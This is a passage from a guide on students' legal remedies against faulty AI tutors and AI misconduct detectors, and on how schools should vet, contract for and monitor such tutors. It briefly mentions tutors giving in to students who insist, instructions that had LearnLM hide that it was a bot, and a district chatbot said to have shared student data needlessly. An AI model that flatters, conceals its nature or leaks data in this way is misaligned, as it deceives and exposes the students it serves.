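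Leah will find few similar cases to cite. The OIA's *Casework note* on AI reports that the adjudicator has not received many complaints about AI, and that almost all of them have come from students facing misconduct procedures. But the note also holds universities responsible for assessments that are "fair, valid, and reliable", and Leah can argue that an exam isn't fair to a student whose university gave her the wrong syllabus. The university will reply that the right one was on the course website. That reply is weaker if staff had told students to revise with the tutor.

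School pupils have fewer options, since the OIA covers only higher education. Exam boards in England will review the marking of a GCSE or A-level paper, but that can't help a pupil who revised the wrong topic. The boards also make allowances for illness and similar misfortunes, but not for a school's failure to prepare its pupils. A pupil can complain to the school and its governors, who can apologise or pay for a resit but can't change the grade. American students normally appeal within their school or college. Federal privacy law lets them ask for corrections to inaccurate records, but not for a different judgement of their work.

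### Suing for negligence

To win a negligence claim, Leah has to prove that the university owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that the carelessness caused her to fail, and that she suffered a loss the law compensates. American courts usually reject claims about bad teaching, which they call *educational malpractice*, because they find no duty of care.

The leading case is *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976). A young man who had graduated from high school with the reading ability of a fifth-grader sued his school district, and a California appeal court ruled against him. The judges said that educators disagree about how to teach, so courts have no accepted standard for judging a school. The cause and even the injury are also hard to establish, because many things outside school affect whether a child learns to read. The judges also worried that a large number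 of claims would take public money away from schools.

New York's highest court reached the same result in *Donohue v. Copiague Union Free School District* (1979), a case brought by a graduate who could not read well enough to fill in a job application. The judges accepted that his claim might fit the ordinary definition of negligence, but rejected it on public policy grounds because they would have had to second-guess the daily running of schools. They also noted that parents could take complaints to the state's education commissioner.

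Leah can answer many of these objections. A court can see that the tutor used the wrong syllabus without choosing between theories of teaching. Her blank answers are fairly good evidence of the cause, and missing the pass mark by six is a definite injury. The fear of many lawsuits and the courts' reluctance to supervise schools remain.

That reluctance has defeated even specific claims. In *Hoffman v. Board of Education* (1979), a New York school placed a child of normal intelligence in classes for children with intellectual disabilities. A psychologist had recommended retesting him within two years, but the school didn't, and he stayed in those classes for more than a decade. A jury awarded him damages, but the state's highest court overturned the award. Montana's supreme court is a rare exception. In 1982 it accepted that a school owed a duty of care when it placed a child in special education.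 Leah would probably lose in most states.

Leah might do slightly better against the company that supplied the tutor. Its lawyers can't easily argue that a lawsuit would interfere with the running of public schools. But her loss is purely economic, meaning she has lost money or prospects without physical injury or property damage, and American courts often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence cases. The company would also blame the university for leaving the old syllabus in the folder.

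English courts are more open to these claims in principle. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that an educational psychologist could owe a duty of care to a pupil whose dyslexia went unrecognised. Students still rarely win. Faiz Siddiqui sued the University of Oxford over his history degree, arguing that poor teaching on one course had kept him from a first and a career in law. The High Court let the claim go to trial but dismissed it in 2018, finding that the teaching had not been negligent. Leah has better evidence than he had, because she can identify a false sentence and count the marks she lost.

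### Contract and consumer law

Leah's contract is with the university, which bought the tutor and gave her a login. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, the university must teach her with reasonable care and skill. If it doesn't, she can ask it to put the service right, for instance with extra teaching and a new exam, or ask for some of her money back. If the course cost £1,600 and a court valued the tutor at a tenth of the teaching, a full refund for the tutor would be £160. She could also claim for further losses, such as the cost of an extra term, but she would have to prove that the university's failure caused them, much as in a negligence claim.

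Pupils at state schools can't use this route, because they have no contract with the school. A family that pays for its own subscription to an AI tutor can, though the price of the subscription is usually small compared with the loss.

American courts look for a specific promise, so that students can't relabel a malpractice claim as a breach of contract. In *Ross v. Creighton University* (1992), a basketball player left university with the overall language skills of a fourth-grader and the reading skills of a seventh-grader. A federal appeals court rejected his malpractice claim but let him argue that the university had promised him particular academic support and then provided none of it. Leah would need a similar promise, such as a university web page saying that the tutor always follows the current syllabus. A general claim that the tutor "supports your success" wouldn't be enough.

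Nearly every provider warns that its chatbot can make mistakes, and many also limit their liability. A British university can't use its terms to exclude its duty of reasonable care towards a consumer, so a line such as "we accept no responsibility for AI answers" probably wouldn't defeat Leah's claim. A prominent warning could still hurt her case, because it affects how far she could reasonably rely on the tutor. American courts enforce limits on liability more readily, and many companies' terms also require disputes to go to private arbitration.

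### The airline's chatbot

Leah's best analogy is a case from outside education, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A passenger asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying the ticket, but the airline didn't give it after travel, as another page of the same website explained. Air Canada refused to pay, and the passenger took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

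The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found Air Canada liable for *negligent misrepresentation*. The airline owed the passenger a duty of care and had been careless about the accuracy of the answer, which was false, and the passenger had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded the passenger 650.88 Canadian dollars, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

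Much of this applies to Leah's case. Her university put the tutor on its own course site, the false answer was about the university's own exam, and the correct document was elsewhere on the same site. A university would also find it hard to argue that the tutor, not the university, was responsible for the answer.

The analogy is weaker on damages. The tribunal could calculate the passenger's loss by subtracting one fare from another, but Leah has to persuade a court that she would have passed and then put a dollar value on passing. The decision also binds no other court, even in British Columbia. American courts might treat her claim as educational malpractice under another name. The student in *Peter W.* also alleged that the school had wrongly told his mother he was reading at or near grade level, and the court would not let him sue for negligent misrepresentation either.

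I expect this claim to work best for small, definite losses. If the tutor gave Leah the wrong registration deadline and she had to pay a £60 late fee, her case would look almost exactly like the airline passenger's.

### Is a misleading tutor a defective product?

Under product liability law, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends this rule to software, including AI systems used over the internet. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so a tutor already on sale by then stays under the older rules. Disputes may arise over whether a later update can turn an old tutor into a new product.

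Several of its provisions would help a student. A company can't exclude this liability by contract, and if a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals, introductory notes meant to guide courts in interpreting an EU law, state that a warning alone doesn't make an unsafe product safe and that manufacturers must account for how children are likely to behave.

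None of this is likely to help Leah, because a lost grade isn't damage under the directive. Article 6 limits compensation to death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. The recitals expressly exclude pure economic loss. The directive also treats a product as defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a tutor that teaches badly but hurts nobody doesn't qualify.

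If failing the exam caused Leah depression that a doctor diagnosed, she would have a recognised type of damage and could claim the resulting costs. She would still have to convince the court that the tutor was unsafe and that this caused her illness. A student would have a stronger case if a chemistry tutor told them to heat a sealed flask and the flask exploded, or if a writing tool destroyed the only copy of their dissertation.

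Even the chemistry student faces a difficulty, because the recitals treat software as a product but don't treat information as one. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the printed copy.

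A company could make the same argument about a sentence from a chatbot. I think the chemistry student has the stronger case, since the software produces the sentence while running, and the recitals recognise that software can do damage "through its execution". But no ruling under the new directive has settled the point yet. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida drew a similar line under American law, allowing a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed over the app's design but not over the ideas expressed in it.

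Under the directive, anyone who develops a product for their own use, or puts their own name on someone else's product, also counts as a manufacturer. A European university that built its own assistant, as Maryland did, or sold someone else's under its own brand could therefore be liable for injuries.

### When is an education system "high-risk"?

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, mainly imposes duties on companies and institutions, and gives individuals fewer rights. The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems and fall on the *provider*, which supplies the system, and the *deployer*, such as the school or university that uses it. The Act gives British students no rights at a British university, so we will assume for now that Leah studies in the Netherlands.

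Point 3 of the Act's Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding who gets into an institution or programme, or assigning students to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limits the second high-risk use, evaluating learning outcomes, to systems that feed into *summative* assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification. It excludes *formative* assessment, which helps a student improve. Tutors that give feedback, and adaptive programs that adjust the difficulty of exercises, are therefore not high-risk, even though a tutor might seem to evaluate learning outcomes every time it marks an answer.

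The classification can change with how staff use the results. One of the Commission's examples is a personalised learning assistant that writes end-of-unit reports on each student. It mainly supports learning, but it becomes high-risk because the teacher uses the reports when deciding final grades. If Leah's lecturer based 5% of the course mark on the tutor's estimate of her mastery, the tutor would be high-risk too. Using such an estimate to move school pupils into a lower set would probably fall under the third use instead.

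The AI examiners that Sarne and colleagues tested would clearly be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because their scores count towards grades. A program that only averages marks from a teacher's own tests would not be, because the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks. Software that students choose for themselves is not high-risk either, unless it leads to a recognised qualification.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concludes from the draft that a company marketing a general-purpose system for high-risk uses might not avoid the high-risk category by excluding those uses in its terms. The firm's examples are recruitment, legal research and public services, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that advertised its chatbot for grading and then banned grading in its terms.

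The Commission published the guidelines as a draft in May 2026. The final version should follow by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities will probably follow them.

### The right to complain and the right to an explanation

Under Article 85, anyone with reason to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work (Eduverse, *Remedies and penalties*), but it doesn't have to award the student anything. Leah would also need to identify a breach, and a false answer is not in itself a breach.

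If a school used AI to judge from webcam video whether pupils were bored or anxious, a student would have a much stronger complaint, because the Act has prohibited using AI to infer emotions in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

Article 86, the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, is more useful to an individual. It applies when a university bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects a student in a way the student considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The student can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. A student who failed an exam marked by an AI could use this right, but Leah couldn't, because her tutor isn't high-risk and a human marked her paper.

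AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, published an early argument that Article 86 may achieve little in practice, partly because it overlaps with an existing right under the EU's data protection law. An explanation doesn't change a grade, but it can supply the evidence for an appeal, which students often lack.

The EU postponed some of the Act's duties but not others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start date of the rules for high-risk education systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

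Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Articles 85 and 86 among the exceptions, so both have applied since August 2026. A student can now complain about a breach of the rules already in force. It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply to the education list until December 2027.

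Some systems will have longer to comply. Suppose a company launches a grading program in March 2027 and never significantly changes its design. The high-risk rules won't apply to it unless it is meant for public authorities, in which case the company and the institutions using it have until 2 August 2030. So a student at a state university might wait more than three years for protection, and one at a private college might never get it for that program. The EU presumably expects most companies to redesign their software sooner, which seems likely because AI models change every few months.

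### A student accused on a detector's word

Daniel is another invented student on Leah's course. He wrote his data report himself and used Grammarly, a writing assistant, to correct his English. Turnitin's detector rated most of the report as AI-generated, and the university has accused him of misconduct. The university has to prove its accusation, whereas Leah has to prove that somebody harmed her.

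In England and Wales the institution must prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to have happened. At a 5% false-positive rate, more than a third of the flagged students in the invented class were innocent. Each flag was still more likely to be right than wrong, so a panel that applied this standard to the flag alone would find all of those innocent students guilty. A fair process therefore has to gather evidence about the particular student.

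The OIA's advice to universities covers most of what Daniel would need:

- The university should tell him in writing which rule it thinks he broke and why, and give him all the evidence, including the detector's report.
- The panel should understand the detector's limits and weigh its result against other evidence.
- If staff question him about the report in an oral exam (a viva), they should allow for the time since he wrote it.
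- He should have a chance to explain how he worked and to show notes and drafts.
- If staff compare the report with his earlier work, they should tell him which pieces they used.
- Staff should ask whether his first language or a disability made his writing look suspicious, or affected his understanding of the rules.
- The panel should give reasons for its penalty, including why a lighter one wouldn't do.

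In July 2025 the OIA published summaries of six complaints about AI. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) reported that the ombudsman had criticised universities for relying too heavily on detection software.

Daniel's case resembles one in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). After Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework, the university held a viva, decided that the student didn't understand the work well enough, and gave it zero. The student appealed, arguing that the viva had come long after the work and that using Grammarly had seemed acceptable for someone whose first language wasn't English. The OIA found the complaint justified.

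In another case, a panel considered a transcript of the student's viva and found undeclared AI use and collusion. The student had to retake the module, with no cap on the mark. The OIA found the student's complaint partly justified.

The OIA rejected the third student's complaint. Examiners had concerns about the student's dissertation, and in the viva the student told them that AI had helped to write it. The university required students to declare AI use on a form, and this student hadn't done so. The university didn't need to rely on software because the student had admitted using AI and the rule was clear.

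An American case came out the same way for similar reasons. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), the parents of a high-school student in Hingham, Massachusetts, asked a federal court to order the school to clear his record and raise his grade on a history project. After Turnitin flagged the work, the teacher checked the document's history and found that the student had spent about 52 minutes on it, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The text also cited books that don't exist. The judge declined to issue the order, finding that the school had good grounds for its conclusion and had told students about its expectations for AI.

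Accused students have won in American courts too. A New York judge overturned Adelphi University's finding against a student whose history essay Turnitin had flagged, ruling that the decision had no valid basis, and ordered the university to clear his record.

The legal test in the United States depends on whether the institution is public or private. Public schools and universities are part of government, so the Constitution requires them to give a student notice and a chance to respond before a suspension, as the Supreme Court held in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975). Private universities don't have this duty, but courts can overturn their decisions if the university ignored its own rules or acted arbitrarily. In either case, judges mostly review how the institution reached its decision and rarely decide for themselves who wrote the disputed work.

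Under the draft guidelines, the EU's AI Act mostly won't help students against AI detectors. The European Commission reads the fourth high-risk use, monitoring during tests, as covering only controlled exams, and gives checking submitted essays for plagiarism as an example of what falls outside it. The Commission doesn't mention AI detectors, but the same reasoning would exclude them. Software that analysed Daniel's keystrokes during an online exam would therefore be high-risk, but not software that accused him over a report he wrote at home.

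Data protection law may fill part of this gap. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can generally refuse to be subject to significant decisions made entirely by computer. Where the law allows such a decision, they can ask for a human to review it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a computer-generated score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. Article 22 might therefore apply even when a university panel made the final decision, if the panel simply accepted Turnitin's percentage. No court seems to have applied this reasoning to an AI detector yet.

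Daniel's most useful evidence is his own version history for the report, his notes, the dated data files, and the text before and after Grammarly. He can also offer to explain his analysis soon, while he remembers it. If the university accepts that he wrote the report but decides that using Grammarly was against the rules, the dispute shifts from the detector to what the course told students, and he should ask for the exact wording.

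If the student wins, he should get his mark back and a clean record. Compensation is less common, though the £6,000 award shows it is possible when a university handles an accusation badly.

### The routes compared

| Route | Against whom | What the student must prove | What the student can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade appeal or complaint | School or university | That it gave false information or ran the course unfairly | A new attempt, an apology, sometimes a refund |
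| OIA complaint | University in England or Wales | That the university acted unfairly, after using its own procedures | A recommended remedy, such as a fresh decision or compensation |
| Negligence | School, university or provider | Duty, carelessness, cause and loss | Damages, though most American courts refuse claims about teaching |
| Contract or consumer law | Whoever the student has a contract with, usually the university | A broken promise, or a lack of reasonable care | Repeat teaching, part of the price, sometimes further losses |
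| Negligent misrepresentation | School, university or provider | A careless false statement, reasonable reliance and loss | The money lost by relying on it |
| EU product liability | Manufacturer, including a university that brands the tutor as its own | An unsafe product that caused injury, property damage or loss of data | Compensation for that damage, but not for a lost grade alone |
| AI Act complaint | Provider or deployer | Grounds to think that somebody broke the Act | Possible action by the authority, but no grade or money |
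| AI Act explanation | School or university in the EU | A harmful decision based on a high-risk system | An explanation to use in an appeal |
| Data protection request | Anyone who holds the student's data | For a copy, only identity; for human review in the EU, a significant automated decision | Chat logs and detector reports, or a review by a person |
| Appeal against a misconduct finding | School or university | Weak evidence or an unfair process, since the university must prove the misconduct | A clean record, and the mark restored or a new attempt |

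## What should schools check before and during use?

Leah's tutor gave her the wrong syllabus because staff had left an old file in a folder. A better language model would have read the same file. But the tutoring company could have made its software show the date of every document it used, and the lecturer could have asked the tutor a few questions before term, starting with what the exam covers. These checks take minutes, but people tend to skip them unless the university makes them part of somebody's job.

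### Who can stop which failure

| Who | What they can prevent | What they can catch later | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer, such as OpenAI or Google | False facts, giving in to a student who insists | Faults that appear in many products | Which course the model is helping with |
| Tutoring company | Answer leakage, missed signs of distress, untested model changes | Wrong replies in the logs | What the teacher taught, and how students do in exams |
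| School or university | Out-of-date course materials, alerts that reach nobody | A fall in unassisted test results | The tutor's hidden instructions |
| Teacher | Use of the tutor for work students should do alone | A mistake that several students share | Private chats, unless the software shows them |
| Regulator | Sales of products without basic safeguards, if it has the power | Problems that many schools report | Individual conversations |

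Many failures happen when one of these parties doesn't tell another about a change. For example, a developer releases a new model, the tutoring company switches to it overnight, and nobody tells the teacher who tried out the old one in August. Or the software sends an alert about a distressed student to a staff member who left in July.

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, the main guidance in England, make the company that deals directly with the school responsible for ensuring that the product meets them, even where a standard depends on the model developer. The school then has one company to contact, but it still has to make sure that somebody reads the product's alerts.

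### What evidence to ask for

The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on American schools since 2015, sorts evidence for a programme into four tiers. Some federal money for struggling schools can go only to programmes in the top three.

| Tier | What it requires | Where evidence on AI tutors might fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strong | A well-run randomised trial with a significant positive result | The Medly trial, if reviewers accept its dropout |
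| 2, moderate | A well-run comparison of similar groups without random assignment | The Goblins study, if reviewers accept how it matched students |
| 3, promising | A correlation, with statistical controls for differences between students | Records showing that students who practise more score higher |
| 4, demonstrates a rationale | Good reasons to expect a benefit, and a plan to study it | Expert ratings of a tutor's replies, or research on human tutoring |

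The tiers rank a study's design. Buyers also need to know how large the effect was and what the comparison group was doing, which a Tier 1 label doesn't show. The label may also cover only part of a product. In the Taipei trial, for example, the gain came from the algorithm that chose problems, not from access to the chatbot. A label earned with a 2024 model also stays in place after the company replaces that model.

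A school should ask the company which version of the tool it tested, what it compared the tool with, and how many students used it voluntarily. It should also ask whether students took a test without AI, and who wrote that test. Many companies won't have good answers. Bellwether (2026), an American education nonprofit, notes that formal research on effectiveness is slow and that few independent sources evaluate AI tools.

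If no trial has tested a product, a school can compare it with tutoring that is known to work. The SCALE Initiative suggests asking which features of effective human tutoring the product keeps, changes or drops. These features include frequent sessions, good instruction, responses to each student's data, and a relationship that keeps students coming back. Most AI tutors lack that relationship, so the school would have to provide it.

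### England's standards on answers and wellbeing

The standards, updated in January 2026, apply to products for schools and colleges. They are guidance and not legally binding in themselves, although some overlap with laws on data protection and online safety.

By default, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with hints or partial steps, ask the student to try, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". The software should also detect when students avoid doing the thinking themselves, for instance by pasting text into an answer box or clicking to reveal a solution, and report this to teachers. The Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* explains that pupils learn when they make a real effort before they get help.

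This rule resembles the safeguards in GPT Tutor, which prevented a loss in the Turkish trial but didn't produce a gain. It is a sensible default but may be too strict for the first lesson on a topic, because beginners often learn well by studying worked examples. Software will also struggle to tell a genuine attempt from an answer like "x = 1" typed to get past the rule.

The wellbeing standards are more demanding. The product should look for signs of distress, including mentions of self-harm, sudden bursts of requests for help and heavy use at night. It should then direct the student to people who can help and, where necessary, alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. The company must confirm that person's contact details before the school can switch the product on. The product should also have time limits that students can't bypass.

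A school should ask how many false alarms to expect from software that flags students in distress. Suppose students have 2,500 conversations with a tutor in a week, and five involve a student in real distress. If the software catches all five but also flags 1% of the rest, the safeguarding lead gets about 30 alerts, one in six of them real. If it flags 5% of the rest, the lead gets about 130 alerts, one in 26 of them real, and a busy lead may stop reading them carefully.

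Products should also avoid seeming like people, which rules out most names, avatars and sentences beginning "I think". Goblins would probably fail this standard because it uses a talking cartoon of the class teacher, and so would the 2025 instructions that told LearnLM to hide that it was a bot. The standards rule out flattery, sycophancy and unjustified confidence too. They don't set an acceptable rate of wrong explanations, so a school has to set its own.

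When the standards came out, Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools in schools wouldn't yet meet them. In November 2026 the government opened a consultation on a product certification scheme that would cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). Lucas (2026) reported in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the Department for Education would run the scheme itself and might make it compulsory if few companies join.

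Certification would save schools a lot of work, but it would cover only safety, so a certified tutor could still teach students nothing. How the department checks tutors also matters. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, told Parliament that independent audits of how systems behave should replace checks based on documents.

Schools may find the government's overall position unclear. A week after the consultation opened, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported the view of education minister Paul Waugh. The government clearly expects schools to use AI tutors under the scheme, and these are a kind of chatbot, so he may have meant general-purpose ones.

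### Guidance in the United States

American schools get much less guidance from their national government. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Education told schools in a letter that they could spend federal grants on AI. According to K-12 Dive, the letter's principles are that AI projects should be led by educators, ethical, accessible, transparent and compliant with privacy law. These principles are too broad for a school to test a product against.

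The letter also allows spending on AI to enhance high-impact tutoring, which is intensive tutoring by people. The SCALE Initiative says AI-led tutoring doesn't yet meet the definition of high-impact tutoring or have comparable evidence behind it, so a district shouldn't assume that an AI tutor bought with this money will produce similar gains.

A second federal letter, in August 2026, dealt with the educational value of technology and screen time (THE Journal, *Department of Education Issues New Guidance on Education Technology and Screen Time*, 2026). On 3 December the administration withdrew more than 100 guidance documents, including one about AI bias in schools (Klein, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*, 2026). The civil rights laws behind that document still apply.

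States have been more active. The Education Commission of the States' *State Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidelines* (2026) describes an Ohio law requiring every district to adopt an AI policy and an Arkansas law requiring a human employee to make any final decision. California published new guidance for its public schools in January 2026.

Most state proposals on AI in schools would leave the checking to school districts. *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026), by the American education policy group ExcelinEd, found that most wouldn't require companies to keep auditable records of conversations or to show that anyone had tested a tool for accuracy before students used it. Some large districts have acted on their own. Chicago began blocking unapproved AI products from its network in December 2025, according to Stateline. New York City went further in September 2026 and banned generative AI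 for students up to eighth grade, but Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that days before term the city hadn't said which tools the ban covered.

### The chatbot that Los Angeles switched off

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed. It was more of a personal assistant than a tutor, meant to tell students and parents about grades and attendance and point them to learning software. The district had agreed to pay a start-up called AllHere up to $6 million over five years.

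About three months later AllHere put most of its staff on leave, and the district switched the chatbot off. It had already paid about $3 million. A former AllHere engineer told The 74 that the software had unnecessarily shared students' personal information with outside companies. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged the founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that AllHere had claimed about $3.7 million in revenue for 2020, when the true figure was about $11,000.

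The failure of the district's main supplier did not depend on whether Ed gave good answers, so a trial of the chatbot's replies would have missed it. Before signing, a buyer can check a company's accounts, call the schools it lists as customers, and ask which other companies will receive student data. A small pilot also limits the loss if the supplier fails.

### What to put in the contract

| Subject | Term to ask for | Why it matters |
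|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every message, with the time, the model version and any course text the tutor drew on, in a form the school can search | Staff can find everyone who got the same wrong explanation |
| Model changes | Notice of, say, 30 days, with the company's test results for the new version | Earlier checks say little about a new model |
| Error correction | A fix the same day for a safety problem and within, say, a week for a wrong explanation | Students may have an exam soon |
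| Data | No training on student work without permission, and deletion when the contract ends or the company fails | Chats can contain private matters |
| Leaving | The right to stop without penalty, and a copy of the school's materials and records | The school can act on its own stopping rule |

Schools can base these terms on published examples. Alabama's model terms, for instance, limit how companies may use student data. England's standards cover some of the same points. Under them, products should record students' messages and the replies, and companies should test new models before release and get permission before using pupils' work commercially.

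Companies can also change a product that schools already depend on. Jiang (2026) reports in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* that Google plans to give schools a switch that turns AI on or off, and that schools will soon have to decide how to set it. SREB, a group of 16 southern states, advises planning for price rises and the cost of switching to another product.

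Public promises are weaker than contract terms, so a school that relies on a company's promise should copy it into the contract. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* reports that Microsoft announced safety and privacy commitments for schools in December 2026, and that critics wanted more.

Some states, including California, are exploring contracts that pay companies according to student results. Those results have to be measured by a test that students take without assistance. If payment depended on homework scores, the company would earn most from a tutor that gave students the answers.

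### Reading a sample of conversations

Suppose a tutor sends 20,000 messages a week, roughly what 1,300 students would receive at the pace of the 2025 Eedi trial. If 0.1% are wrong, about the rate reported for LearnLM's drafts, it sends 20 wrong messages a week and 760 over a 38-week school year. If the errors were spread randomly among the students, more than 40% of them would get at least one.

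Staff can't read 20,000 messages, so suppose they read 300, chosen at random, and find no errors. The chance of that is

chance of a clean sample = (1 − error rate)^300

Suppose a school checks a random sample of 300 of the 20,000 messages its AI tutor sends each week. If 1% of all the messages are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is about 5%, so a clean sample is good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%. But a 1% error rate would mean 200 wrong messages a week. If the rate is 0.1%, the sample will contain no errors 74% of the time, even though the tutor sends about 20 wrong messages a week.

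To rule out error rates above 0.1%, staff would have to read about 3,000 messages without finding an error. At half a minute each, that takes 25 hours. They could spread the reading over ten weeks, at two and a half hours a week, but they would have to start again if the model changed. The calculation also assumes that the reader spots every error. A reader who misses half the errors and finds none in 300 messages can rule out only rates above 2%.

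A second AI model can help staff find more errors in the messages they read. Suppose it rechecks all 20,000 messages from one week, catches 16 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct messages. A person then reads about 216 messages and finds 16 errors. If they read 216 messages chosen at random each week instead, they would find an error only about one week in five. But different models tend to make the same mistakes, so staff should still read some messages at random.

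Reviewers need to read the whole conversation to catch some errors, such as a long lesson on something the student already knew.

### Letting students report errors, and telling the others

Every reply should have a button for reporting a mistake, and reports should go to both the company and a named person at the school. Students won't report most errors. At the rate in the statistics experiment, they would report about three of the 20. So a week without reports is weak evidence that the tutor made no errors.

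After even one report of a wrong explanation, staff should search the logs for other students who got it. A model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, as GPT-5.1 did with two of the physics questions.

If Leah had reported the answer about hypothesis tests in November, staff could have removed the old syllabus, found every reply that drew on it, and written to those students. The message should state both the false claim and the correct information. If the logs don't show which document the tutor used, the lecturer should write to all 120 students, because an unnecessary message takes only a minute to read and a student who isn't told can fail the exam.

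This is a reason to keep chat logs for longer than the company needs them. A university could keep them until the deadline for appeals has passed and let only a few people search them. It could delete practice scores and estimates of mastery sooner.

### Testing without the tutor

Every month or so, students should take a ten-minute supervised quiz on topics they have practised with the tutor. If their results fall well short of the tutor's estimates of mastery, those estimates may be too high.

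It is much harder for one school to find out whether the tutor helps. A school of 1,300 could let chance decide which half of its students start in September and which half in January, then test everyone in December. Even if earlier scores explained half the variation in results, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √0.5 × √(1/650 + 1/650) ≈ 0.08 SD

That is enough to detect a loss as large as the 0.2 SD in Turkey, but probably not a gain as small as Khanmigo's 0.06 SD. A school's own tests are therefore more useful for detecting harm than for proving that the product works.

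### Deciding in advance when to stop

A school should write down its stopping rule before it starts using a tutor, because once it has paid for the tutor and trained its staff, it will find reasons to carry on. For the weekly sample of 300 messages, the rule might be to pause the tutor if three or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 0.1%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in 280 weeks. If the rate is 1%, the school would pause the tutor in the first week 58% of the time and within two weeks 82%.

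A stricter rule of two errors would detect the 1% error rate in the first week 80% of the time, but would cause a false alarm about once every 27 weeks. Reading another 300 messages after two errors before deciding is a reasonable compromise.

A school should switch the tutor off the same day after even one case in which it encourages a student to do something dangerous or a distress alert fails to reach anyone. A sharp fall in unassisted results, or a change of model without notice, justifies a pause until someone has investigated. Teachers also need another activity ready for students, or it will be hard to stop using the tutor in the middle of a lesson.

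### Reporting failures beyond the school

Some public registers collect AI failures in education along with those in other fields. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the Chinese homework study, *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance*. The entry is based on news articles, and AI wrote its summary. Another register, the AI Incident Database, is a nonprofit project that lets the public submit reports.

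These registers can show a buyer what has gone badly wrong elsewhere, but they will rarely include smaller errors, such as a false explanation of brackets, because newspapers don't cover them. The company's own error log would include them, so a school should ask to see it, including errors that other schools reported. If a company serves thousands of schools and its log is empty, it probably isn't checking for errors.

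### Can a small school do all this?

A strong objection to these checks is that only large institutions have the staff for them. In England, only 16% of schools said they fully met the government's existing digital standards, according to techUK (2025), a trade association. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* says that many American districts can't evaluate companies' claims or negotiate protective contracts. Sampling is also harder for a small school, because ruling out a 1% error rate takes about 300 error-free messages whether the school has 200 students or 2,000.

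Schools could share most of the work. Ten small schools using the same tutor could each read 30 messages, which takes about 15 minutes, and pool the results. ExcelinEd's *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026) would have each state review tools and publish a list. But it requires the state to update its criteria only every two years, which is slow when companies change models every few months. Bellwether says state agencies usually lack the technical capacity to assess companies' claims in depth, so a list may be less thorough than it looks.

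The company can also do more of the checking, and the contract can require it to sample its own messages and publish the results. It has an interest in finding few errors, so someone independent should repeat part of the work. The UK Safer Internet Centre makes a similar point about school filtering software. Its statement, reposted by Powell in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*, says that responsibility for children's safety online "cannot rest with schools alone", but also that accreditation is no guarantee.

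A small school can reduce the risk by using the tutor for fewer things. Mathematics practice in class, with an answer key in the software and a teacher in the room, needs much less monitoring than open-ended chat at home. The school still has to do a few jobs itself, such as checking its own course materials, naming someone to receive safeguarding alerts and reports of errors, and giving the monthly quiz. If it can't manage those, it should let only teachers use the tutor, for planning lessons, until it can.
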